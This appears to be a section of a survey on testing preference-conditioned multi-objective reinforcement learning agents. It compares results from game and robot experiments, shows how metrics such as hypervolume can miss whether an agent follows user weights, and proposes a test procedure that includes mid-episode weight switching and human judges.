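De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the standard measures could distinguish a steerable agent from two baselines that were not steerable. The steerable agent used weight-conditioned multi-objective PPO. One baseline used the same algorithm without the weights as an input, and the other used ordinary PPO trained on a single combined reward.

The experiments used three games. In Tetris, the preference dimensions were clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes competed to eat food and the remains of dead snakes while avoiding collisions. In the MOBA, a simplified battle game between two teams of five, the agents gained experience, destroyed towers and tried not to die.

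For each algorithm and game, they trained 30 agents from different random seeds and evaluated the best runs, chosen by success at the game and by return under equal weights. The steerable agent played a batch of episodes under each of 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

| Game | Hypervolume: PPO | Hypervolume: no weight input | Hypervolume: steerable | Rank correlations of the steerable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
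| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Experience 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | Avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, remains −0.66 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | Line clearing 0.87, dropping 0.73, rotating 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO scored better on hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. Cosine similarity was tied at 0.783 in Snake. The steerable agent stood out consistently only on sparsity, where it scored worst in every game because varied outcomes are further apart.

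In the MOBA experiment, the study rescaled returns to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst of them, so the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO scored 1.330, so it came close to the best observed return on all three dimensions at once. Almost any user would have been better off with PPO, even though it ignored her preference. Hypervolume was therefore a fair guide to quality in this game, but it did not measure whether the agent followed the stated preference.

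The rank correlations are much more informative because they show which preference weights work as intended. Snakes avoided death far more reliably when avoiding it had a higher weight, but they ate fewer remains as the weight on remains increased. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. Food earned 0.1 and remains 0.01, so eating remains was worth more than eating food only when their weight was more than ten times that of food. That could explain a weak response but not, by itself, a reversed one. The supply of remains also depends on the other snakes, so comparing the rewards for a single agent isn't enough to establish the cause.

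The study selects only the best runs, so it doesn't show how often training produces a controllable agent. It also omits correlations for the baselines because the baselines never receive the weights. Their returns still vary a little by chance, so reporting those correlations would have shown how large a correlation can arise by chance.

### Size of the response and side effects

In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measure how much the agent responds to a change in the weights. They trained a simulated humanoid on energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness, plus a fixed reward for walking in the right direction. They raised the weight on each of the five style dimensions in turn from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 steps, sharing the rest equally among the others. They recorded how steeply the intended score rose, how much the other scores changed,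 and the share of weight pairs that gave returns in the right order. They set the reward to zero after a fall so that a style that makes the robot fall cannot score well.

They compared several places in the PPO algorithm to combine the dimensions. Adding up the rewards at the start gave an average response of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for combining the advantages later. But the early method also changed the other dimensions more (0.29 compared with 0.11). In a second simulator, the responses were much closer (0.51 and 0.49) and the later method had the larger hypervolume, so neither method is clearly better for steering.

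With late combination, the order was right for 98% of pairs on foot clearance but only 53% on smoothness, where guessing would give about 50%. The average over all five dimensions was 81%, high enough that a reader who saw only the average could miss that the smoothness control hardly works.

The slope is an average over equally spaced steps, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last matter. A control that rises smoothly therefore gets the same score as one that jumps halfway. The measure of side effects also counts every change in the other dimensions as unwanted, even though their weights have fallen and the user has asked for some loss. Target strengths would allow a cleaner test because the tester could change the target for speed without changing the others.

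### Switching the weights mid-episode

All these tests keep the preference weights fixed during an episode, but the owner may change her mind while the robot is walking. A policy that is good at both sprinting and strolling can still make the robot fall when it switches between them.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues include one demonstration in Tetris, in which the agent played for 1,000 steps, about a minute. At step 500, the weights changed from an equal split between dropping pieces and clearing lines to rotation alone. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often. They attribute the delay to a network layer that carries information over from earlier steps. They do not give its length, and a single episode can't show how much it varies.

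Tests on humanoids have similar gaps. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to trade off following commands against yielding to a push. They switched the weights every four seconds in 12-second simulated trials and reported smooth transitions without instability. They support this with plotted curves but give no numbers for delay or overshoot.

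Delay and overshoot are easy to define. Suppose the robot walks at 1.0 metre per second under the old weights, and at 0.4 in separate episodes that use the new weights throughout. The intended change is 0.6. The delay is the time until the speed comes within 0.06 of 0.4, a tenth of the intended change, and stays there. If the robot slows to 0.28 before recovering, it has overshot by 0.12, or 20% of the intended change.

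Changing the weights gradually can make a transition safer. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to choose the weights, updates them less often than the robot acts and penalises abrupt changes. It relaxes the penalty when the robot's commands or posture change quickly. Gradual changes should reduce overshoot but lengthen the delay, which is a reason to report both.

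### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for the walking robot:

1. *Hold out some weights.* Leave gaps and ends out of the training range, as in the Shattered and Narrow versions of D4MORL, and report results there separately. Huang and colleagues test only within the range used in training.
2. *Compare with agents that can't be steered.* Run a fixed agent, specialists trained for single weight vectors, and the steerable agent with mismatched weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) compares one steerable traffic-light controller with fixed-weight specialists, using 11 weights and ten evaluation seeds.
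3. *Switch the weights mid-episode.* Switch in both directions and at different points in the stride. Report delay, overshoot and falls, and compare each run with one from the same starting state in which the weights never change.
4. *Report each dimension separately.* Give its rank correlation, the size of its response and the full curve. Averages over people can mislead too, so the traffic study also reports the delay of the worst-affected 10% of vehicles other than buses.
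5. *Use independent judges.* Measure physical qualities directly. Leng and colleagues pulled their real robot with a force gauge and needed about 10 newtons, against more than 25 for a robot trained without the yielding objective. For human likeness, use a score trained on different people's answers to different clips.
6. *Include people.* Show them clips from before and after a switch, in random order, and ask which has more of the requested quality and whether anything else changed. AlignDiff's sorting test is a good model, provided that the report counts "no visible difference" separately from wrong answers.

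Tests should also let people set the controls themselves. If an owner keeps adjusting the speed weight and still doesn't get the pace she wants, she has found a problem that no test with prescribed weights would reveal. Long trials should include a comparison group, because the agent may be changing what participants want.

Every step should cover all the training seeds, not just the best run. This takes a lot of computation, because Huang and colleagues' sweeps alone use 75 weight vectors per agent. Fast simulators make it practical. De las Heras Molins and colleagues built their games on a fast training library, and each run took about 3 to 17 minutes.

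### Benchmarks available in 2026

MO-Gymnasium, the standard collection of tasks, supplies environments that return a reward vector through a common interface. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* date its first mature version to June 2023. The tasks range from small grid worlds to simulated hoppers and runners. *Performance assessments*, from the companion MORL-Baselines library, recommends measures including hypervolume, sparsity, the number of points on the front and expected utility. None of these four shows whether raising the weight on an objective raises the return for that objective.

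Janwani and colleagues run the same kind of experiment with MO-Playground, which simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. They report speed-ups of 26 to 271 times over older methods that run on ordinary processors, and judge the trained policies by hypervolume. The newer *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also evaluates its teams of agents by hypervolume, along with expected utility and sparsity.

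*GraphAllocBench* tests whether an agent follows the stated preference. In its 19 problems, an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands, and designers can give the Pareto front dents and gaps. On the smaller problems, a program can try every allocation to find the true front, so evaluators can distinguish an agent's failure from a limit of the task. The benchmark adds an ordering score, Spearman's correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the dimensions.

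Hypervolume and the ordering score can conflict on the largest problems, which have 100 demands. In one, replacing a simple network with a graph network that has learned pooling raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, which alone would suggest a clear success, but lowered the ordering score from 0.82 to 0.54. If the rescaling maps a correlation of 0 to a score of 0.5, as is usual, a score of 0.54 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.08.

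The benchmark also reports the share of an agent's outcomes that none of its other outcomes dominates. For the method with the strongest hypervolume on most problems, this share was between 9% and 22% on three problems with five dimensions. On these problems, most users of that agent could have done at least as well on every dimension, and better on one, by stating a different preference. The measure can fail to detect an agent that ignores the stated preference, because if an agent always does the same thing, none of its outcomes dominates another.

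Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) object in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the field has mostly tested agents in static environments. A robot that follows its preference weights on a flat floor may not follow them on gravel. The traffic study is an exception because it included a test across road networks from three cities.

Benchmarks for learning from comparisons usually replace people with programs, as Mu and colleagues did. The simulated teachers in *LEMUR* (2026) have conflicting preference weights, but each teacher's weights stay fixed. None of these robot and game benchmarks seems to include a standard switching test or a panel of human judges, so an agent can rank first on all of them before anyone has watched it respond to a request.
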